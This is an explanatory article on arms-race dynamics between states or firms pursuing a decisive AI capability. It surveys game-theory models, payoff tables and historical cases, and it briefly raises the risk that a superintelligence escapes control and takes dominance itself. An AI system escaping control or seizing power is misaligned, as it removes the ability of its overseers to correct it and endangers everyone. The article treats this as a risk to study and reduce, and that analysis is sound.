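# Arms-race dynamics when a rival power or civilisation seeks a strategically decisive AI technology

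## The holder's choice when a rival wants the same technology

Arms-race dynamics are the pressures that lead rivals to build up weapons, or the technology behind them, because each expects the other to do the same. They take an unusual form when the technology is so powerful that whoever gets it first might win permanently. Recent writing on that case mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would greatly exceed them at nearly all. A state or company that has such a capability or leads in developing it, here called the holder, may have good reasons to go slowly, lock it away or abandon it. A rival that seeks the same capability, or seeks to deny it to the holder, gives the holder reasons to do the opposite.

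Suppose that a government learns from one of its laboratories that a new AI system can switch off any other country's air defences and military communications. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the US military academy's Modern War Institute, describes a possible "wonder weapon" of this kind, which overrides cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. The government's spies report that a rival is perhaps a year behind, but the laboratory's engineers do not fully understand what they have built and want two years to test it.

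The government can develop the system further, keep it in reserve, use it, share it or give it up. If nobody else were close to having one, the engineers would get their two years to develop it. A system kept in reserve would work as well in ten years as today, so there would be no hurry to use it, and giving it up would lose only the good it might have done.

If a rival is a year behind, a holder that spends two years on testing may finish second. Further development therefore looks more attractive, and its dangers more acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI if the alternative were to lag behind. As the rival catches up, the holder's unused system becomes less useful each month for getting its way but more valuable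 as insurance. The holder can threaten to respond in kind, and can check its own defences for the weaknesses such a system would exploit.

Sharing the technology might calm the rival. Karl Mueller, a strategist writing in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, lists technology exchange as one way to reassure an opponent, but notes that it also tends to make the opponent better able to attack. The presence of a rival weakens the case for giving the system up more than the case for any other option. The holder loses its protection if the rival carries on, and it may get no credit for the sacrifice, because a government cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of its software.

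### Keeping and using

The holder may keep the system only for its own safety, but the rival still faces a neighbour that can switch off its defences at will. In the classic account of this problem, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and that those states respond. He gives the example of Britain, which needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. Whatever Britain intended, the same fleet could cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain (correctly, in Jervis's view) but overlooked how its own fleet looked to Germany.

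The dilemma is worse for states that would suffer more from misjudging a rival. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions because it was an island. Austria had strong powers on every side, and by the time it was sure of a threat, it might be too late to respond. A technology that disables all defences would leave everyone as exposed as Austria was.

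Jervis also asks two questions about attack and defence that help to separate the pressure to keep a capability from the pressure to use it. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar that the other side spends on attack. If it takes more, both sides have to keep building. The second is whether, with the forces that exist today, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

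The answers often go together, but in 1914 they differed. Britain and Germany had both spent heavily on battleships, yet when war came each navy prepared to defend itself, because mines, submarines and coastal forts made an assault on the enemy's harbours hopeless. The armies, however, rushed to attack, because their commanders believed whoever moved first would gain a lead the other could never make up.

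For the government that has the technology, the pressures to keep it and to use it can conflict. A way into the rival's networks may work only once, since the rival will close the hole after the first attack, so a holder that values the system as insurance has a strong reason not to use it. A holder that fears the technology and would willingly destroy its own copy may still be strongly tempted to use it once, against the rival's laboratories, so that nobody has it.

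Early use comes in two forms. In a preventive attack, a state strikes because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. For example, the holder might destroy the rival's data centres this spring because it expects the rival to catch up by next spring. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the other side is about to. The holder might disable the rival's defences tonight because it expects missiles tomorrow. Mueller points out that pre-emption may be lawful, while mere prevention usually is not. He considers preventive attack the most likely route from an AI race to war. The losing side is the most obvious attacker, but Mueller notes that a preventive attack could also appeal to a state that already has AGI and wants to preserve its lead. He adds that the rival might be content to let the holder develop the technology first and then steal the results, which should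 ease tensions a little.

The holder could promise not to exploit its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this option for the United States and finds two obstacles. First, the gains from exploiting an overwhelming lead might be so large that an aggressive state would make the same promise and break it later. Second, intentions change, because leaders are replaced or because power changes the people who have it. Theorists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a party that is growing stronger has no way to bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about realistic cases, because a rival that doubts whether an overwhelming lead is possible, or whether the holder would want to abuse it, needs less reassurance to keep it from attacking.

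### What coming first is worth

A rival puts more pressure on the holder to race when coming second is worth little. The first-mover advantage is the difference between what the first to get a technology gains and what the second gains. If one country develops a malaria vaccine in March and another in September, the second still gets nearly everything it wanted, so the advantage is small. If the first country's AI system can stop the second's from ever working, the second gains nothing and the advantage is the technology's full value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause, and represents the first-mover advantage as a number between 0 and 1. In the model, a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as that number falls.

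The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition, which an online reading group led by KatjaGrace (2014) used in *Superintelligence 7*, is technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Later definitions stress that the position must last. Under the one Patell and Guest adopt, the winner secures the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be a much higher bar than the ability to destroy, and that a technology sufficient to rule the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now.

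People dispute whether history contains a small-scale example. One member of the reading group proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others objected that disease caused much of the defeat and that many local rebels joined the Spaniards. Years later Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argued that the second objection supports the comparison, because an AI bent on conquest would find local allies too.

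Kokotajlo also argues, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a lead like the one in the laboratory case could be enough. He reasons that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI makes change 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, a range that includes the holder's one-year lead. Both the claim about the 30-year lead and the speed-up are guesses, and Kokotajlo notes that no country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution.

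Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the lead would be so large or so durable. AI may improve in steps too small for the owner of the newest model to dominate a competitor one step behind. With present security, a determined state can also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so a competitor able to use them could erase a year's lead with one theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the strongest form of the opposite view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, where he writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

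The holder cannot wait for this argument to be settled. According to Mueller, stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and a rival that wrongly believes the technology gives a decisive advantage has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

### Two versions of the game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to see when a rival really does force the holder's hand. Reduce the options to two, racing and holding back, and score each outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The holder's score comes first in each cell. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

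| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Holder races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The holder does better by racing whether the rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and score 2, though each would score 3 if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

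In a coordination game, joint restraint is what each side likes best:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Holder races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best by matching what the other does. There are therefore two equilibria, a good one in which both hold back and a bad one in which both race, and which one they reach depends on trust. Jervis illustrates the problem with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which leaves the rest with nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter may suspect that a companion has misunderstood the plan or cannot resist a rabbit, and voicing this suspicion makes desertion more likely.

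The tables differ only in whether sole possession beats joint restraint, and the danger of racing can reverse that order. Suppose racing risks a disaster that would hit both sides, which lowers both sides' scores by two points whenever either races. Racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma then earns 2, less than the 3 for joint restraint, so the game becomes a coordination game. Roussel and colleagues find this shift in their model as the harm from losing control of a superintelligence rises. If the harm is great enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. They also find a case in which the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

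Much therefore depends on whether leaders consider joint restraint at all. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the results if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and favoured building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### Why AI is the candidate

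Three properties make AI a better candidate for this role than a new missile or aircraft. First, it is software, so a holder with enough computer chips can run many copies of its best system, and a thief needs to steal only one. Second, it may speed up its own development, because AI systems can help design their successors. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of this in the AI engineering that coding agents already do. Third, outsiders find it hard to measure. Satellites can count aircraft, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, add that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to pry into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Theft tends to shorten a lead, while self-improvement tends to lengthen it. Since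 neither side can measure the gap well, the holder has to choose without knowing whether a rival that is "perhaps a year behind" is actually four months behind, or three years.

### What can count as evidence

No government is known to have faced this exact choice with an AI system, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models show which assumptions produce a race and which allow a stop, but the modeller has to supply the crucial numbers, such as how much harm a disaster would do. Military assessments of whether an AI could find submarines or blind an enemy's radars rest on engineering judgement about machines that nobody has built.

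Historical cases show how leaders acted under real pressure. The atomic bomb is the closest parallel, but the cases are few, and a bomb, unlike AI software, could not copy itself. Statistical studies cover many more rivalries and can establish how often arms races preceded wars, but they have more trouble showing that the races caused the wars. In experiments and war games, researchers can change one condition at a time and watch what players do, but the players lose nothing when they start a war. The conduct of governments and AI companies, above all in the United States and China, is the most directly relevant evidence. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a company that says a rival forces it to hurry may only be making an excuse. Nobody has observed an extraterrestrial civilisation, so conclusions about how one would act as a rival have to come from theory and human cases.

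## One-shot models of the race: when speeding up beats caution

Whether a holder and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser, how dangerous it is to hurry, and how much hurrying improves the odds of winning. One-shot models, in which each side chooses only once, leave out bargaining and changes of mind, but they make it possible to calculate the point at which hurrying stops being the better choice.

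### Safety as the price of speed

Most later models of an AI race build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

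A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At enmity 0 it does not care which team succeeds, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can overtake only by dropping below 0.3. Winning at that level is worth about 0.3 to the laggard, because its AI would have only a 30% chance of working. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − enmity). If enmity is 0.4, this is also 0.3, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity is 1, letting the leader win is worth zero, so the laggard would rather risk overtaking, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

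The general rule follows from the same comparison. The laggard stays put as long as the leader's safety minus the lead is no more than the leader's safety multiplied by 1 minus enmity. Rearranging gives the highest level of safety the leader can afford:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5 at enmity 0.4, but only 0.2 at enmity 1, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can take every precaution.

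Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. For two teams at enmity 1, with capabilities drawn evenly from between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both. A team that knows neither capability has little to gain by reducing its precautions, since capability will probably decide the race anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when the other is weak too. When both capabilities are known, the leader reduces its precautions whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

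The ranking can change with the parameters. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the same formulas give a 56% risk if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything, so openness lowers the risk. Complete ignorance is still safest, but no government can choose it.

### What luck changes

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the higher score always wins, so a team that is behind knows exactly how many precautions it must drop to get ahead. Real research depends partly on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how reliably the higher score wins. A team that is ahead by 0.2 wins about 60% of the time at decisiveness 2, 77% at 6 and 98% at 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong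 and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution a team drops raises its chance of winning by more. Luck also changes the result on how knowing a rival's capability affects safety. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find a wide gap and feel less pressure to rush, or find a narrow one and cut corners on safety. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, open information is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, above which secrecy is safer.

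Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The case shows that a false belief about a rival can drive a build-up, but it fits the model loosely because much of the race was about how many missiles to make rather than how carefully to develop a new technology.

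The practical advice would be to share information early, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to share less near the end of the race. But decisiveness is hard to measure. A government deciding whether to publish its progress in AI cannot tell whether decisiveness is above or below 6, or whether 6 is the right threshold for its own case.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause one, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Both sides then take fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that a developer that skips safety steps moves faster but bears the risk alone. If that were true of superintelligence, a state could protect itself from disaster by staying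 careful, but its own care would not be enough if a rival's mistake could harm everyone.

### Where the switch comes

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country is certain to build AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

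Let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.3. Two countries at the baseline pace each have an even chance of 100 or 40, which averages 70. A country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 40, which averages 82, minus c. The holder's expected payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder stays at baseline** | 70, 70 | 58 − c, 82 − c |
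| **Holder accelerates** | 82 − c, 58 − c | 70 − c, 70 − c |

Against a cautious rival, the holder gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, which here is 0.2 × 60 = 12, and loses c. Accelerating is therefore worthwhile only if c is less than 12. If c is 5, a country that accelerates alone gets 77, rather than the 70 it would get if both were cautious. Each country therefore accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 65. If c is 20, accelerating alone yields only 62, so two cautious countries have no reason to accelerate.

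Both sides could still end up racing. Against a rival that accelerates, the holder gets 70 − c if it also accelerates and 58 − c if it does not. Holding back therefore loses it 12 whatever the value of c, because c is subtracted either way. Even if c were a million, joint racing would remain an equilibrium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe they share.

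This assumes that everyone loses the full c as soon as one country accelerates. If each accelerating country instead adds its own c, everyone loses 2c when both accelerate. Against an accelerating rival, the holder then gets 70 − 2c by accelerating too and 58 − c by staying slow. Staying slow is better when c is above 12, so joint racing stops being stable at the same point where joint caution becomes stable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that players might choose differently if a second racer raised the risk. When its rival is already racing, the holder's choice depends more on the danger its own racing would add than on the total danger.

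The RAND model also assumes that both governments agree about c. If they disagree, one government's low estimate can be enough to make both accelerate. Suppose one puts c at 20 and the other at 5. The less worried government accelerates whatever the other does. If the more worried one foresees this, it accelerates too, because it prefers a payoff of 50 to one of 38.

Other things besides fear of disaster can make joint caution stable. If the second country got 80 instead of 40, perhaps because the winner had credibly promised to share the technology, the switch point would fall from 12 to 4. If instead accelerating gave only a slight edge, so that x was 0.45, the switch point would fall to 3. Repeated choices and reliable monitoring can also help, although in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two companies adjust their speed over time, racing and slowing down are both still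 stable at intermediate levels of danger.

### When one side is ahead

The two countries in the RAND model are evenly matched, whereas Roussel and colleagues let one lead. They also make the danger depend on who wins, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winning state raced and none if it paused. They base the 15% on surveys in which experts put the risk of extinction at around 5% and the risk of a wider range of disasters higher. They measure the harm from a catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

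Four situations can arise, depending on which outcomes are stable. The model's formulas give the following ranges of harm when the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part:

| What is stable | Evenly matched | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only joint racing ("Preemption") | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Joint racing and joint pausing ("Trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
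| Only joint pausing ("Safe Harmony") | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

With a lead of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states race or both pause. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance falls to 62%. Racing too would restore the 88%, but the winner would then certainly have cut corners, and the risk of catastrophe would be 15%. Pausing lowers that risk to about 6%. The leader prefers to pause once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 1.4.

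The laggard, by contrast, has only a 12% chance of winning if it pauses, and losing is worth nothing to it. Racing against a paused leader raises that chance to 38%, and the laggard keeps racing until the harm reaches 3.6. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a laggard that is not very capable, or whose relations with the leader are only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

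A burst of speed changes the odds most when the two sides are close. A state that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and the rival's falls to 18%. Each side is therefore strongly tempted to race, and is badly hurt if it alone pauses. As a result, joint racing can persist until the harm reaches 8.9 when the sides are level, but only until 1.4 when one leads by 0.2. However, the range in which racing is the only stable outcome extends furthest, to a harm of about 3.1, when one side leads by about 0.13. At that gap, the laggard has less to lose by gambling than an equal would, and the leader is not far enough ahead to ignore the laggard.

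If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, joint pausing between equals becomes stable at a harm of 0.8, and joint racing disappears at 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty in the model has an even larger effect on racing. Joint racing between equals then disappears at a harm of about 2.2, because neither side can be confident that cutting corners will win. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' findings on decisive races.

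Enough fear ends joint racing in this model, though no amount could end it in the RAND model, because here a state that pauses against a racing rival can still win. Between equals it does so 18% of the time, and those victories are safe, so pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If the harm is large enough, that reduction makes pausing worthwhile. But a state that really stopped work could not win. Its pause would leave the risk at 15%, and racing would again be the better reply to racing, however great the harm.

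"Pausing" in this model is therefore closer to careful development than to the moratorium on superintelligence that Roussel and colleagues want to defend. The model supports the claim that fear of losing control can make caution rational even for a selfish actor, but it gives much weaker support to stopping unilaterally.

They also argue that governments increasingly see the harm as large, citing opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. These are signs of concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still value winning more than avoiding the harm.

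### The case for racing and the case that it defeats itself

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race and that China is still in contention. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, the main reason for alarm is that China might be able to establish a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world if it reached superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner thinks controlling superintelligent systems is a hard technical problem that researchers can probably solve.

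*Against racing to AGI* fairly reconstructs the argument it opposes. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. In response to worries about safety, supporters add that slowing AI down could also slow safety research, because researchers may need the most advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, and those systems may eventually do much of the safety research themselves.

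If, in the RAND model's terms, A is vastly larger than B, c is modest, and the rival's racing means that the holder will incur most of c whatever it does, then the holder should race. Aschenbrenner also thinks that a healthy lead will be decisive for safety. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since a leader with more room can take more precautions. But teams in their model do not choose their capabilities, so it leaves out the possibility that a country hurrying to widen its lead may sacrifice the safety it wanted the lead for.

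In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the prize is enormous and argue that this counts against racing. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race makes war between great powers more likely. They add that it makes loss of control more likely and undermines liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust problem, as in a coordination game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

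Their argument challenges a simplification in the RAND model, which sets the sizes of the prize and the danger separately. Suppose instead that the two rise together, and that c is always more than a fifth of the gap between A and B. With x at 0.3, joint caution is then stable however large the prize is, because a prize ten times as big brings ten times the danger. Claiming that the stakes are higher therefore does not strengthen the case for racing. The argument's weak point is its assumption that danger rises in proportion to the prize. This is most plausible for preventive war, since a rival has more reason to attack if it expects to be dominated. It is less obvious for technical accidents, because a system with greater military value is not necessarily harder to control.

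*Against racing to AGI* argues that a race is more dangerous, and its prize less certain, than the case for racing assumes. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone scores 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and holding back alone 0. It then lowers joint racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else. With these scores, racing is no longer better than restraint when the rival holds back.

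Racing only ties with holding back if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, it still scores 1 against 0 for holding back. On these numbers, a country with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they argue that such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Their scores also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than domination by a rival. Including it could push the score for joint racing below 0, but it would also lower the score for holding back alone, since a lone racer can cause extinction too. The table would favour restraint only if two racers were sufficiently more dangerous than one.

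They have two good reasons to think the supporters underestimate the danger. First, even if AI does what its developers intend, the developers could still misuse it, or a rival could still start a war. Second, safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, but they also need time to study them. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation before the next replaces it.

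Rendall and colleagues add that a country that decides to race may not gain the dominant position. At most one country can win, and it may be a rival. Even if the country wins, its superintelligence may escape control and take the dominant position itself. A holder that expects a 15% chance of this should count only 85% of A before subtracting the harm. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others, partly because they think China is not yet committed to a race and American haste might provoke one.

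Only one of the two disagreements is about the prize. Katzke and Futerman share Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would be decisive, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, B moves closer to A, and the holder has less reason to race even if the danger is small. Whether the military advantage would be real is largely a question for engineers and strategists.

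The other disagreement, about how the danger is shared, is harder to settle and matters more once a rival is already racing. If the danger comes only from the winner's system, a holder that is more careful than its rival can make the world safer by joining the race and winning. But if every hurried project can cause its own catastrophe, or if each new racer makes the others hurry more, the holder adds to the danger by joining. The second case could well apply to AI, since a project that loses the race but keeps developing its system can still lose control of it later.

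## Models over time: when two rivals can stop

In the one-shot models, a state that pauses has to hope that its rival is pausing too. When a race unfolds over months or years, the rival can see the pause and decide whether to follow. This makes restraint easier in some conditions but harder in others, where each side waits for the other to stop first.

### Richardson's equations

The classic model of an arms race over time comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. It consists of two equations:

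yearly change in A's arms = k × B's arms − a × A's arms + g

yearly change in B's arms = l × A's arms − b × B's arms + h

Each country arms faster the more weapons its rival has (k and l) and more slowly the more weapons of its own it is already paying for (a and b). Its grievances (g and h) lead it to arm even against an unarmed rival.

If a × b is greater than k × l, cost restrains the two countries more than fear drives them, and the build-up levels off. If a × b is smaller and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit. Take two identical countries that start with nothing, count their arms in billions of dollars and each have a grievance of 5:

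| | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable** (reaction 0.1, cost 0.2) | 32 | 43 | 48 |
| **Runaway** (reaction 0.2, cost 0.1) | 86 | 319 | 954 |

The stable pair approaches a ceiling of 50. The runaway pair has the same two coefficients the other way round.

Richardson compared the model with the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took its exponential growth as support. But Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons. Most surveys of the statistical work find limited evidence that real rivals follow stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan appeared to do so from 1962 until about 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

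Richardson's equations leave out what matters most about a technology that might settle a contest for good. They include no point at which one side wins and no prize for getting there first. Arms cost money in the model but cannot cause an accident that ruins both countries. The model also leaves out decision-making, and Richardson himself called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

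### How far a race goes

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a shared disaster and lets each side choose when to stop, though the prize is a lasting share of profits rather than a single victory. Two AI firms start with equal technology and develop it at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival sees immediately that it has stopped. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

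While either firm is still developing, both face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster ends all profits for both. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

If a firm's rival has already stopped, another month of development would raise all the firm's future profits by some percentage, but might also wipe them all out. The firm should continue as long as the percentage gain per month is larger than the hazard rate, which is the monthly risk of that loss, and stop when the two are equal. The gain and the risk apply to the same future profits, so the size of those profits and the firm's patience don't affect when it should stop.

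Suppose that a firm's profit is its share of a fixed market, (1 + own) ÷ (2 + own + rival), where "own" and "rival" are the years each firm has spent on development. The hazard rate for disaster is 0.05 a year. If the rival stays at zero, the firm's share rises from a half to two-thirds after one year and four-fifths after three. At that point, further development raises its profit at a rate of only 5% a year, which equals the hazard rate, so the firm stops. The cumulative risk of disaster by then is about 14%.

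Two evenly matched firms have more reason to continue. After three years each still has half the market, and a firm that pulled ahead would raise its profit at a rate of 12.5% a year. That rate does not fall to 5% until year 9, when the cumulative risk has reached about 36%.

These two dates are the lower and upper bounds on how far the more advanced firm goes. The lower bound is where a firm with no active rival would stop. The last firm to stop goes at least that far, because in this model a rival's progress never makes a firm's own progress less valuable. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it always believed its rival was about to stop.

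In the example, both firms continue until year 9. If one stopped at year 4, its rival would continue until almost year 7 and take a larger share, so each does better by waiting. At year 9 each has half the market, as it did at the start, so they have run a 36% risk of ruin without gaining any market share. An enforceable agreement in year 0 would have avoided that entire risk. With other payoffs, the firms can stop at different times, both before the upper bound.

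The proof that they go no further uses backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Suppose it is year 9 and one firm has already stopped. The other stops too, because going on alone now adds less to its profits than the hazard takes away. Now suppose both are still developing. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop immediately, so stopping gives it a safe tie. Going on would not be worth the danger even in the best case, where the rival stands still, so both stop.

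Before year 9 the firms are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, since each wants to continue even if the other stops. After that they are in a coordination game, which they can solve if they can see each other. In the RAND model, by contrast, a player that holds back cannot prompt its rival to do the same.

The result assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends when development does. If firms could start again, threats to resume might keep a race going beyond year 9 or hold both firms to a much earlier stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that remains dangerous after development stops. A firm then compares its gain only with the extra danger that further development would add. With a constant hazard of 5%, there is no extra danger, so the firms in the example would never stop. Raising the background danger can prolong such a race, because firms that expect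 to lose everything anyway have little to lose by continuing.

### When news travels slowly

When one firm stops, its rival may not find out immediately. Until it does, the rival keeps developing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and racing until a disaster occurs becomes an equilibrium. Stopping together is still an equilibrium too, but the firms may not reach it. The delay would be extreme for rivals in different star systems, because news cannot travel faster than light.

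With quicker news, the firms always stop eventually. But each would prefer to stop second, because the second to stop gains a small lead, so they may go past the upper bound while each waits for the other to stop. Holding out for long does not benefit them, since the lead is worth only what a firm can gain during the news delay, while every further month of racing harms both. If news is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

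Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example of firms that have already reached the point where both should stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% a year and reduces its rival's at 25%, and firms discount the future at 10%. The hazard rate is 1, so disaster would arrive after a year on average. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Slow news alone therefore does little harm when each firm is sure that the other wants to avoid disaster.

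### When neither side trusts the other

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. In the same numerical example, a firm expects the equivalent of 10 years' profit if both stop now, 1.18 years' if both race until disaster, and 0.74 if it stops while the other never does. Trust is the probability each firm gives to its rival being willing to stop. When news takes four years on average, there are three zones:

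- Below about 7% trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between about 7% and 30%, willing firms may stop immediately on an agreed date, but racing to disaster is also an equilibrium.
- Above about 30%, stopping first is worth the gamble if the rival seems too likely to hold out. Two willing firms can still fail to stop, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. At 60% trust, the chance is at most 8%.

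Faster monitoring does not always help. Suppose trust is about 8%. A firm that stops when its rival never will loses 0.44 years' profit compared with racing, and it thinks there is a 92% chance that its rival is of that kind. The expected loss is 0.40. A firm stops only if it expects to gain more than this in the event that the rival is willing. It can stop on an agreed date, which saves it the danger of racing on while it waits for proof that the rival has stopped. Or it can stop first and count on the rival to follow. The gains, already weighted by the 8% chance, are:

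| Average delay | Stopping on the agreed date | Stopping first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.49 | 0.08 | Joint stop possible |
| 1 year | 0.26 | 0.29 | Only racing |
| 3 months | 0.09 | 0.54 | One can stop and the other follow |

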